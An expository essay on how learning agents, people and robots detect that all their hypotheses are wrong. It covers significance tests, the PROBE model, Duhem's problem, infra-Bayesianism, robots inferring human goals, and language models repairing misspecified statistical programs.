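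Every long sequence is improbable, so a learning agent can't easily use low probability as a reason to reject a hypothesis. Suppose the agent uses "30% heads" and rejects it when the news has a probability below ε = 0.001. After 20 flips, every possible sequence has a probability below 0.001, even 20 tails in a row, which is the most likely one. If the agent treats the exact sequence as the news, it will always reject "30% heads" by then, even when it is true. If it treats each flip as separate news, it will never reject the hypothesis, because neither result ever has a probability below 30%.

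The rule works as intended if the news is something like "at least 50 heads in 100 flips", which has a probability of about 1 in 45,000. But the agent has to choose a test statistic, as in Fisher's significance tests. Even an exact count won't work, because 300,000 heads in a million flips also has a probability below 0.001.

An unnecessary rejection may do little damage. If "30% heads" is true, it will usually still be the most probable hypothesis on the list, so the agent will choose it again. For the same reason, rejection doesn't help if the true hypothesis is missing from the list. An agent with only "30% heads" and "80% heads" on its list will return to "30% heads" however often the rule rejects it. Ortoleva's main aim was to describe how people overreact to surprising news, so these problems matter only if the rule is used to detect missing hypotheses.

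An agent that abandons a hypothesis after a failed test also violates Bayes' rule, which exposes it to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2010) shows that these losses are small if the agent rarely changes its model this way.

For instance, suppose an agent is sure that a coin has a 30% chance of landing heads, but will switch to 50% if it sees at least 50 heads in 100 flips. Before the flips, a bookmaker buys a ticket from the agent for 30 cents. The ticket pays $1 if flip 101 lands heads, and the sale is cancelled if the agent doesn't switch. If the agent does switch, it will be willing to buy the ticket back for 50 cents, losing 20 cents. The bookmaker also sells the agent insurance that pays 20 cents if it switches, at the price the agent considers fair. The agent now loses the price of the insurance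 whatever happens, but because it sees only a 1 in 45,000 chance of switching, that price is about 0.0004 cents.

### How people decide that nothing they know is working

People seem to monitor whether any strategy they know is reliable, and to try something new when none is. In *Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity*, Collins and Koechlin (2012) studied this by having 22 people press one of four buttons each time they saw one of three digits. For each digit, one button gave a reward 90% of the time and the others 10%. The correct buttons all changed without warning every 36 to 54 trials. In one session the new combinations of digits and buttons were almost always unfamiliar, while in the other the same three combinations kept returning.

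After a change, people's accuracy rose from about 2% to about 90% within 30 trials. They also recovered faster when an old combination returned, so they had remembered it.

Collins and Koechlin compared several models of this behaviour. The best-fitting one, PROBE, estimates the probability that each known strategy suits the current situation and the probability that none does. It represents "none" by random predictions, which treat all outcomes as equally likely. If no strategy is more than 50% likely to be reliable, the model creates a new one, partly from old strategies in memory. The new strategy is provisional, and the model discards it if an old one proves reliable first.

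In a rival model, the agent tries something new only when random predictions seem more reliable than every known strategy. If two strategies each have a 40% chance of being reliable and there is a 20% chance that neither is, an agent using PROBE would try something new, but an agent using the rival model would continue with one of the two. The rival model fitted people's choices less well than PROBE did, so people seem to start looking for alternatives before they have strong evidence that all their known strategies are unreliable.

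Two failures in a row are enough to bring the strategy's probability below 50% in a simplified version of PROBE with one well-established strategy, a 3% chance of change on each trial, and rewards expected 90% of the time. In the experiment, people tried new buttons most often about three or four trials after a change.

The best-fitting version of PROBE tracked about three strategies at once. The number was similar in a second experiment with 49 people, where coloured cues signalled the changes, and in a third with 30 people and four recurring combinations.

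About a third of the people in the first two experiments couldn't recall all three recurring combinations afterwards. According to the model, these people accepted new strategies more readily than the others did. In the second experiment, they adapted faster than the others to unfamiliar combinations but more slowly to familiar ones.

In *Foundations of human reasoning in the prefrontal cortex*, Donoso, Collins and Koechlin (2014) looked for the same process in the brain. According to Inserm's *How does the brain adapt to different situations?* (2014), they scanned 40 people aged 18 to 26 during a task inspired by the board game Mastermind. One area at the front of the brain seemed to evaluate whether the current strategy was still reliable, and another seemed to track two or three alternatives.

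*An evolutionary computational theory of prefrontal executive function in decision-making* (Koechlin, 2014) compares strategies with random predictions because the range of possible situations is presumably infinite, so the brain can't calculate how well every unknown alternative would have predicted an outcome.

This shortcut would work for the original coin agent, since random predictions for a coin are the same as "50% heads". But it fails when a wrong hypothesis still predicts better than chance. An agent that believes "30% heads" about a coin that lands heads 20% of the time would never become suspicious. Neither would an agent that believes a coin is fair when its flips actually follow a repeating pattern.

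The experiments are good evidence that people monitor reliability in roughly this way when they choose between simple actions. They don't show that scientists treat theories the same way. Collins and Koechlin also chose which models to compare with PROBE.

### Finding the faulty part

Once an agent decides that something is wrong, it has to work out what. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem observed that a theory yields predictions only in combination with auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work. A failed prediction therefore shows that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

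Dorling (1982) argues in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* that when a prediction fails, Bayes' rule can show whether to blame the theory or an assumption used with it. His example is the moon, which seemed to be gradually speeding up in its orbit. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this, but John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that effects such as tidal friction were too small to matter.

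Dorling supposes that a typical astronomer gave Newton's theory a probability of 90% and the assumption about small effects a probability of 60%. If the two are independent, there are four possibilities:

| Newton's theory | Small effects assumed | Prior probability | Weight after the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 54% | 0 |
| True | False | 36% | 36 |
| False | True | 6% | 0.12 |
| False | False | 4% | 4 |

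The observation rules out the first combination. Only about 2% of the probability that astronomers gave to rival theories was on ones that could explain the result, so the weight of the third row falls from 6 to 0.12. Newton's theory therefore has 36 of the remaining 40.12 units, or 89.7%, and the probability of the assumption falls from 60% to 0.3%.

The assumption would lose far more probability than the theory even if it had been the more probable of the two. If the theory starts at 60% and the assumption at 90%, the theory ends at 56% and the assumption at 6.7%. The theory loses little because its rivals did no better at predicting the result. If every rival had predicted it, the theory would fall from 90% to 78%.

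This convincingly explains why scientists are often right to keep a theory after a failed prediction. But Dorling's 2% has to cover theories nobody had thought of, so it is partly a guess about the catch-all hypothesis.

An agent can avoid some of this guesswork by testing each part separately. In 2011, neutrinos travelling from Geneva to the OPERA detector in Italy seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would. The result was about six standard deviations from zero, so a five-sigma threshold would not have caught the error. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (2011) reports that the team later found a badly connected optical cable, which reduced the light reaching the main clock's receiver.

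*Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) gives the resulting delay as 73 nanoseconds and adds that a clock was also miscalibrated. An important check of the clocks, which assumed nothing about the speed of neutrinos, used cosmic-ray particles that passed through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector. *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012) notes that the two detectors' clocks disagreed by about 73 nanoseconds from mid-2008 until the end of 2011. After the repairs, a dedicated two-week run found that the neutrinos' travel time differed from light's by only 0.6 nanoseconds, well within the margin of error, according to *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector using the 2012 dedicated data* (2012).

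Some faults take much longer to locate. For about twenty years, measurements of the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, disagreed with the prediction of the Standard Model of particle physics. *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues, 2026) describes how a new way of calculating one part of the prediction removed the disagreement.

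*The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025) adopted calculations of this kind, and the difference between prediction and experiment fell to about 0.6 standard deviations. The question is not fully settled, because *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) notes that the older method of calculating the prediction still gives a different result from the new one.

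### Adding hypotheses and testing them again

If no existing part can explain the failure, the agent needs new hypotheses. It should test them on data it didn't use to find them. Suppose a program considers a million rules that all predict different sequences of 20 flips of a fair coin. There is a 95% chance that one of them will match the actual flips. But the chance that this rule will also match the next 20 is about one in a million.

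Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend repeating the whole process, with a variety of tests after each change to the model, because no single test can confirm that a model is right. But each round needs fresh data, and the agent has to keep acting on doubtful hypotheses while it collects that data. An agent that can't collect more data can set some aside for testing from the start, but then it has less to learn from.

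The agent also has to decide what to do with its old beliefs. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, people who encountered an unforeseen event generally kept the relative probabilities of the old possibilities, as they should under reverse Bayesianism, if the new situation contained elements of the old one. Keeping these relative probabilities isn't always reasonable, as the example of the food inspector's contaminated test strips showed.

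### Learning more cautiously

An agent without better hypotheses can use the earlier fix of raising every likelihood to a power w below one. Bayes' rule then becomes

P(h | data) ∝ P(h) × P(data | h)ʷ

Jewson reviews several ways to choose this power, called the learning rate. SafeBayes chooses it to improve predictions, and coarsened posteriors condition on data close to the observations rather than on the exact observations. Other methods adjust w until a 95% interval would contain the value for the nearest hypothesis in about 95% of repeated experiments.

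In the earlier example, the agent estimated an average and assumed noise with a standard deviation of 1, but the true value was 3. A learning rate of 1/9 would give its interval the right width. But one rate can't generally correct several parameters. If the agent also estimates a second quantity whose noise has half the standard deviation it assumes, the same learning rate would make that quantity's interval six times as wide as it should be.

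A lower learning rate also slows the agent down when one of its hypotheses is right. When the coin really did land heads 30% of the time, 8 heads in 25 flips gave odds of about 690,000 to 1 for the correct hypothesis. With a learning rate of 1/9, those odds would be only 4.5 to 1. If the coin is fair, the agent still settles on "30% heads", but more slowly.

The agent can limit the influence of extreme observations instead of slowing down all its learning. The surprisal of an observation grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, so one outlier can dominate an estimate. If 99 measurements average 0 and the hundredth is 100, the estimated average is 1. For an agent that assumes noise with a standard deviation of 1, that is ten standard errors from 0. Jewson describes other measures of fit that reduce this effect. An agent that uses them usually learns less from each observation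 when its hypotheses are right, and when all of them are wrong, it can favour a different hypothesis than it would with surprisal.

*Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that some departures from Bayes' rule can outperform it when all the hypotheses are wrong. But an agent that gives little weight to strange observations may ignore the first signs of a discovery. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues therefore recommend making an analysis insensitive only to the errors its users don't want to study.

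### Leaving part of the world unspecified

An agent can also use less specific hypotheses. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed from Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single distribution. The agent judges each action by its worst expected result across the distributions in that set.

For example, the agent might believe that odd-numbered flips land heads 30% of the time and have no beliefs about even-numbered flips. Suppose someone offers it a bet that wins 50 cents on tails and loses $1 on heads. On an odd-numbered flip, the bet has an expected profit of 5 cents, so the agent accepts. On an even-numbered flip, the worst case is that the coin is certain to land heads and the agent loses $1, so it refuses without having to invent a probability for heads.

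*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the advantage with two players, Bob and Ingrid, who face an opponent called Omega. Omega chooses one of two yes-or-no questions to ask, and yes and no are equally likely for each. The player can bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob is an ordinary Bayesian who assumes that the choice of question doesn't depend on whether he would get it right, so he expects to gain 5 cents and bets. But Omega can predict both the correct answers and Bob's, and asks him a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round.

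Ingrid, who uses infra-Bayesianism, allows for every way that Omega might choose the question. The worst case for any bet is a loss, so she refuses to bet and loses nothing. Bob could also avoid losing if he considered the hypothesis that Omega was choosing questions against him, but Ingrid doesn't need to know how Omega chooses.

The disadvantage is that Ingrid would also refuse to bet if the questions were chosen at random, even though betting would then earn her 5 cents a round. Similarly, an agent that believes only that each flip's chance of heads is between 30% and 80% would refuse the bet that wins $1.20 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If the coin is fair, it misses out on an average of 10 cents a flip, just like the agent that believes "30% heads".

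A set of distributions can still be wrong, for example if a coin lands heads 90% of the time and no distribution in the set allows for that. The agent can test for this with betting methods like those that monitor safety guarantees. A wider set is less likely to be wrong, but it gives less guidance. A hypothesis that allows every possible sequence can never fail a test, and an agent that relies on it would refuse every bet it could lose.

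### Asking someone else

The agent can also hand the decision to someone with better hypotheses, as some robots do when they ask a person for help. Suppose an expert charges $5 to examine the coin, and a wrong hypothesis would cost the agent 10 cents on each of the next 1,000 flips, or $100 in total. Asking is worthwhile if the agent thinks there is more than a 5% chance that its hypotheses are wrong and the expert can correct them. With only 50 flips left, the error would cost no more than the expert's $5 fee, so asking couldn't save money.

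Asking another person takes time as well as money, which may rule it out in an emergency. It helps only if that person can consider a hypothesis that the agent can't. A second agent that knows only "30% heads" and "80% heads" would confidently agree with the first agent given the same flips.

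## How well have robots and language models detected the error?

A robot can ask a person for help and still misunderstand the answer. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of coffee, and its hypotheses about its owner's wishes are different ways to balance speed, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. If the owner wants the cup kept away from their clothes, every hypothesis is wrong. The robot will interpret whatever the owner does as evidence about speed, the table or the laptop.

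### Asking which goal is right

Most methods for learning what a person wants only choose among goals the system already considers. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe one version of this task, which they call inductive ambiguity identification. The system should recognize when its training data don't settle how to treat a new case, and ask a person only then.

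In one parable, an army trained a network to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all those of American tanks from a cloudy day, so the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A better system would recognize that it had no examples of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask about them.

"Knows what it knows" learning turns this into a game, as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* explains. That paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor and colleagues worked. In the game, the learner's hypothesis set includes the true rule, which gives a probability for each input, such as the chance that a person would label a picture "cat". For each new input, the learner can state a probability or say "I don't know". If it states a probability that is off by more than a fixed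 tolerance, it loses. If it says "I don't know", it sees the person's label.

The learner answers only when all the hypotheses that have done well so far agree to within the tolerance. With a small finite set of hypotheses, it can win with high probability and say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

The coin agent would lose this game, because the true rule isn't in its set. Suppose the tolerance is 10 percentage points. Its two hypotheses disagree by 50 points, so it says "I don't know" and watches the coin. After about 50 flips of a fair coin, the odds in favour of "30% heads" are typically around 1,000 to 1, so the agent drops "80% heads". With only one hypothesis left, it answers 30%, which is off by 20 points.

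The same thing can happen with the tanks. Suppose one hypothesis is that the label depends on the type of tank and the other is that it depends on brightness. If the army cares about who is driving, a captured Soviet tank with an American crew should count as American. But if someone photographs it on a sunny day, both hypotheses predict "Soviet", and the learner doesn't ask.

Taylor and colleagues say that an ideal learner would notice patterns that none of its hypotheses can model well, and flag its predictions as doubtful. A 2011 version of the game by István Szita and Csaba Szepesvári covers some cases where none of the hypotheses is true. But even for simple linear hypotheses, the number of questions the learner must ask can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

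MIRI also describes a weaker assumption, called a grain of truth. The learner's prior may be wrong, but it must give every possibility at least 1/k of the probability an ideal prior would. A poor prior can meet this condition, but the coin agent's prior can't, however large k is, because it gives a fair coin a probability of zero.

### A robot that checks whether it would have obeyed

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made an early attempt to check whether any goal in the set is right. They simulated a person who repeatedly orders a robot to take one of 10 actions. Each action has 10 features, and its value to the person is a weighted sum of those features. The person knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from the orders.

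The person usually orders a good action but sometimes makes mistakes:

P(order a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

Here β measures how closely the person's choices follow their goal. If β is 0, the orders are random, and if β is very large, the person almost always orders the best action. In the experiments β was 0.5, so the person was 2.7 times as likely to order an action worth 2 more than another. (Milli and colleagues define β as the reciprocal of this, so their value is 2.)

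A robot that knows all 10 features can learn the weights from many orders and then correct the person's mistakes. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with the right model does better on average than one that always obeys, unless the person never makes mistakes. But a robot that lacks some of the features disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys. Adding irrelevant features does much less harm. The robot obeys more at first but still learns the right weights eventually.

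Their robot detects missing features by checking whether it can make sense of single orders. It obeys the first ten orders whatever they are. For each one, it finds the weights that make that order most probable, ignoring all the others, and works out which action it would have taken with those weights. It then follows this rule:

1. If it would have obeyed nearly all ten orders, it starts to act on its own estimate of the weights.
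2. Otherwise, it concludes that features are probably missing and continues to obey.

The rule works because a robot with enough features can easily explain a single order. If some weights make the ordered action best, the robot's estimated weights will too. A robot with only one feature can't explain most orders, because only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best. Orders to take any of the other eight actions look like mistakes whatever the weight is.

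In the simulations, a robot with this check earned more reward than one without it when features were missing, and just as much when none were. But the check can't detect a small gap in the robot's knowledge. With nine features and 10 possible actions, each action is the best under some choice of weights, barring coincidences. A robot that lacks only one of the 10 features would therefore pass the check whatever the person ordered. The check also relies on obedience being a reasonable fallback, which it isn't if the person's orders are bad enough.

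### A robot arm that estimates how well it understands

A robot can also measure how closely a person's behaviour fits the goals it knows. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had a robot arm do this by inferring β together with the goal. If the person's actions seem almost random whichever known goal the robot assumes, the robot may be missing the real one.

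The robot watches a person guide its arm along a path x. Each hypothesis θ is a set of weights that gives every path a cost, and

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β × cost of x under θ) / Σ exp(−β × cost of x′ under θ)

where x′ runs over all possible paths. The robot approximates the sum with 1,500 sample paths. It starts with equal probabilities for every combination of 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and updates them with Bayes' rule.

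For example, suppose there are only three paths, which have costs of 0, 1 and 2 under some goal. If β is 3, the person takes them about 95%, 5% and 0.2% of the time. If β is 0, each has a probability of one third. Taking the lowest-cost path is therefore evidence for the high β, and taking the highest-cost one is strong evidence for the low β. If a path has a high cost under every goal, taking it is evidence for the low β whichever goal the person has.

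A β near zero is much like the random predictions in PROBE, the model of how people decide that no known strategy is working. It lets the robot represent "none of these goals" and still assign definite probabilities to what the person will do. When every goal's most probable β is below a threshold, the robot can either stop and ask for clarification or ignore the input.

#### Learning from demonstrations

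Twelve people guided the arm as it moved a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's hypotheses covered efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop:

| What people were trying to do | Did the robot know this feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | The right goal with a high β, for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear goal, with the lowest values of β |
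| The same, from a different starting position | No | "Avoid the laptop" with a high β, for some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear goal from one demonstration, but the right one from all 12 |

The robot missed its error in some of the demonstrations from the different starting position because the paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop. Other people demonstrated paths that did not avoid the laptop, and β was low for those. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, it still rated avoiding the laptop as the most likely explanation, but with less confidence than when people really were avoiding it.

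The table caused the opposite problem. The robot had the right feature but the wrong model of how people would act on it. According to its formula, the best path drops straight to the table and then stays just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which the robot treated as a mistake. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing goal from a wrong model of how people pursue their goals.

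#### Learning from a push

A person can also correct the robot by pushing it as it moves. The full calculation was too slow for this, so the robot used a shortcut:

estimated β = k / [2λ × (effort of the push − least effort)]

The "least effort" is the effort of the gentlest push that would have changed the features the robot knows by the same amount. Effort is the squared size of a push, k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ is how much the person is assumed to dislike effort. If a push has an effort of 10 and the least effort is 9, the push was an efficient way to change those features. If the least effort is instead 2, most of the effort was not needed to change them, and the estimate of β is one eighth of what it was in the first case.

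The robot then calculates the probability that the push was about a feature it knows, and multiplies its usual change in weights by that probability. To calibrate this step, Bobu and colleagues asked another 12 people to correct particular features and recorded their pushes. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature (p = 0.0017).

In the main user study, 12 participants corrected a robot that either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. For each kind of correction, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Each participant tried both the new method and an older one that learned fully from every push.

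When the correction was about an unknown feature, the new method led to behaviour closer to what the participant was asked to teach (p = 0.001). Its weights also changed less (p = 0.0025). When the feature was known, neither measure differed significantly between the methods. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method, but didn't think it completed the task better or understood them better.

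This is good evidence that a robot can avoid learning the wrong lesson from a correction. The robot still didn't learn the right lesson, because it had no hypothesis about the feature the person was correcting. The study was also small, and the researchers chose in advance which features the robot would lack.

#### When a richer set hides the error

Bobu and colleagues say the most serious limitation of their method is that the robot may explain a person's behaviour fairly well with the wrong goal and mistake the remaining misfit for ordinary human sloppiness. A richer set of hypotheses makes this more likely, because one of them will usually fit any single demonstration. They say the only remedy is a large and varied set of demonstrations, since a wrong goal is unlikely to fit them all.

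Milli and colleagues recommend giving a robot more features rather than fewer, because a larger set is less likely to exclude the truth. But extra features also make a missing one harder to detect. A robot with nine features is more likely to understand a person than a robot with one, but if it still lacks an important feature, it won't be able to detect this from ten orders.

### Errors about what the person could have done

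Even a robot that knows the right goal can misread a person if it is wrong about their options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

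If the person does something the robot thought impossible, the robot can detect its error from that one action, and Freedman and colleagues say it should then switch to a safe default. They therefore studied the harder cases, in which the person chooses an option the robot expected to be available.

They simulated people who demonstrated routes across a grid that contained lava. In most cases, the robot's error about which routes were available to the person didn't change the route it chose for itself. The robot did worst when it assumed that the person could have taken the best route when they couldn't, and also left out some routes that they could have taken. The average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 or less when the robot made only one of these errors, and the largest loss was 24.7.

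For example, suppose a person can choose only between two long routes through lava, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the other route, and wrongly believes several short, safe routes were available. To the robot, the person seems to have chosen the longest route with the most lava, so it infers that they like long walks and lava.

Estimating β probably wouldn't help here. The person's choice is the worst available under their real goal but the best under the opposite goal, so the robot would take them for an expert pursuing something strange. It would estimate a high β and find no sign of a misfit.

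Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume people have many options, because this makes the worst case less likely. They also suggest that a robot could check its assumptions with the person. In the grid example, it could ask whether the short route was available.

### Robots that ask about neglected features

Two papers from 2026 develop the idea of asking, but they assume that the robot already has a list of the features that might matter. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person teaching a robot to carry coffee. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the cup passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to pay attention to it.

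They give each feature its own β:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ)

where φᵢ is the value of feature i along the path, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently they attend to it. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects the probability. If the person pays no attention to the laptop, βᵢ is zero and the demonstrations fit every possible value of θᵢ equally well.

The robot looks for neglected features by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations. It compares this variation with the variation in simulations where a robot either pursued the feature or ignored it. A language model supplies a prior for which features are relevant, so that the robot doesn't ask about irrelevant ones. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind.

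Merker and colleagues tested this in simulation and with people who taught a real robot arm. The targeted questions helped the robot recover the person's goal significantly better than random questions or more demonstrations did. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot detects neglected features in the same way, but asks people which of several behaviours they prefer. It also uses the detected gaps to correct its beliefs before it asks anything.

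In Bobu's earlier work, the robot ignored input it didn't understand. Both methods let it respond more usefully by asking which features in its list matter. But if the list includes the laptop and not the person's clothes, the robot won't ask about clothes. The methods are therefore closer to identifying ambiguity than to detecting that the list is incomplete.

### Statistical programs that run but are wrong

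Language models now write hypothesis sets in addition to learning from data. In a probabilistic program, a user describes how data might have arisen, leaving some quantities unknown, and the software computes a posterior for those quantities. If the description is wrong, the program can still run normally and return a confident answer.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such programs in *Calibration, Not Compilation*. It has 20 pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong in each pair, and covers 14 types of error. For example, a wrong program might assume bell-shaped noise when large errors are common, or ignore that each measurement depends on the one before. The researchers generated 10 datasets for each pair, for a total of 200 tests.

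Ordinary software tests, which check that a program runs and returns numbers in the right format, caught none of the errors. Statistical tests did much better:

| Tests | Wrong programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration alone | 5% | 5% |
| Predictive checks alone | 56% | 0% |
| Predictive checks, calibration and sampler diagnostics | 62% | 2% |
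| The same, plus comparison with a small library of standard models | 78% | 2% |
| Predictive checks, sampler diagnostics and comparison with the correct program | 88% | 2% |

Simulation-based calibration draws parameters from the program's own prior, simulates data from them, and checks whether the program can recover the parameters. It flagged correct programs as often as wrong ones because it never uses the real data. A program with a wrong model of the world can still recover parameters from data it simulated itself, just as a coherent forecaster always expects to be calibrated.

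The table also shows roughly how much an alternative hypothesis helps. Without one, the tests caught 62% of the errors. Comparing predictions on new data with those of standard models raised this to 78%, and comparing them with the right answer raised it to 88%. So Fisher was right that an agent can often detect an error with no alternative in mind, though having alternatives helps. An agent that lacks the right hypothesis can't make the last of these comparisons.

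The tests missed errors that left the chosen statistics almost unchanged. Even with the correct program for comparison, they detected only 26% of the cases where a program used the wrong formula to connect a prediction to its inputs. They can't detect a wrong causal explanation that makes the same predictions as the right one. A program that makes very vague predictions can also pass, because almost any data fit them.

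False alarms may be more common in practice than the 2% in the table. Some of the tests also raise an alarm when the software computes the posterior inaccurately, even if the hypotheses are right. Xu and colleagues left out mixture models and small neural networks because this happened with the correct programs.

### Whether language models give up a wrong hypothesis

Xu and colleagues also asked 15 language models to repair eight of the wrong programs. Four contained errors that a programmer could see in the code, and nearly every model fixed those. The other four looked reasonable until someone compared them with the data. Each model had up to three rounds to fix a program, with one of three kinds of feedback:

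| Feedback | Repaired, all models | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare warning that the program may be misspecified | 36% | 33% | 75% |
| The news that it passed all software tests | 27% | 33% | 25% |
| A plain description of what the program fails to reproduce | 46% | 92% | 100% |

The description gave the mismatch, for example that the data vary far more than the program predicts, but didn't suggest a fix. It helped most when a model was good enough to use it but couldn't work out what to change without it. Some weaker models repaired nothing even with the description, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83% of attempts with or without it. The percentages for single models come from only 12 attempts each, so the overall figures are more reliable.

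Xu and colleagues conclude that passing software tests gives models false confidence and discourages them from making repairs. That is plausible, but their "no feedback" condition is the bare warning in the table, so part of the difference between 36% and 27% may come from the warning rather than from harm done by the test results.

Also, in one of the four hidden errors, the program describes the right hypotheses but in a form that the software can't explore properly. The repair is to rewrite the same model, so the repair rates don't measure only how often language models give up false hypotheses.

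In a more realistic experiment, nine language models each wrote 45 programs from scratch after reading a neutral description of a task. Among the programs that ran, the share with a statistical error ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47% for GPT-4o-mini, and the software tests again caught none of the errors.

The models then tried to repair these programs. For the seven models that Xu and colleagues judged capable of using feedback, the success rates over 98 programs were:

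| Feedback | Repaired |
|---|---|
| Passed all software tests | 36% |
| Bare warning | 46% |
| Summary of the data | 46% |
| General checklist for statistical modelling | 63% |
| Review by another language model | 71% |
| Description of what the program fails to reproduce | 84% |

A review by another language model was quite useful, but specific evidence of the misfit was more useful. The difference was statistically significant, but not strongly so (p = 0.029). The experiment used a separate correct program to judge each repair, so a model couldn't succeed just by passing the tests that had produced its feedback.

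These experiments don't measure how often a language model would notice by itself that its hypotheses are wrong. The researchers chose the test statistics and thresholds, and even the models with the least help received a warning. A model monitoring its own work would also need to decide when to run a check and which statistic to use. Its repair rate might be lower than in these experiments, or higher if it could examine the data freely.

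The models also had an advantage over the coin agent, because the missing hypotheses were standard ones. When counts vary too much for a Poisson distribution, the usual alternative is a negative binomial distribution, and that advice probably appears many times in a language model's training data. The right hypothesis was missing from the program but available to the model from its training, much like the explanations that Jaynes kept in reserve. A harder experiment would use data from a process with no familiar name, and record separately how often a model rejects its first explanation and how often it finds a better one.
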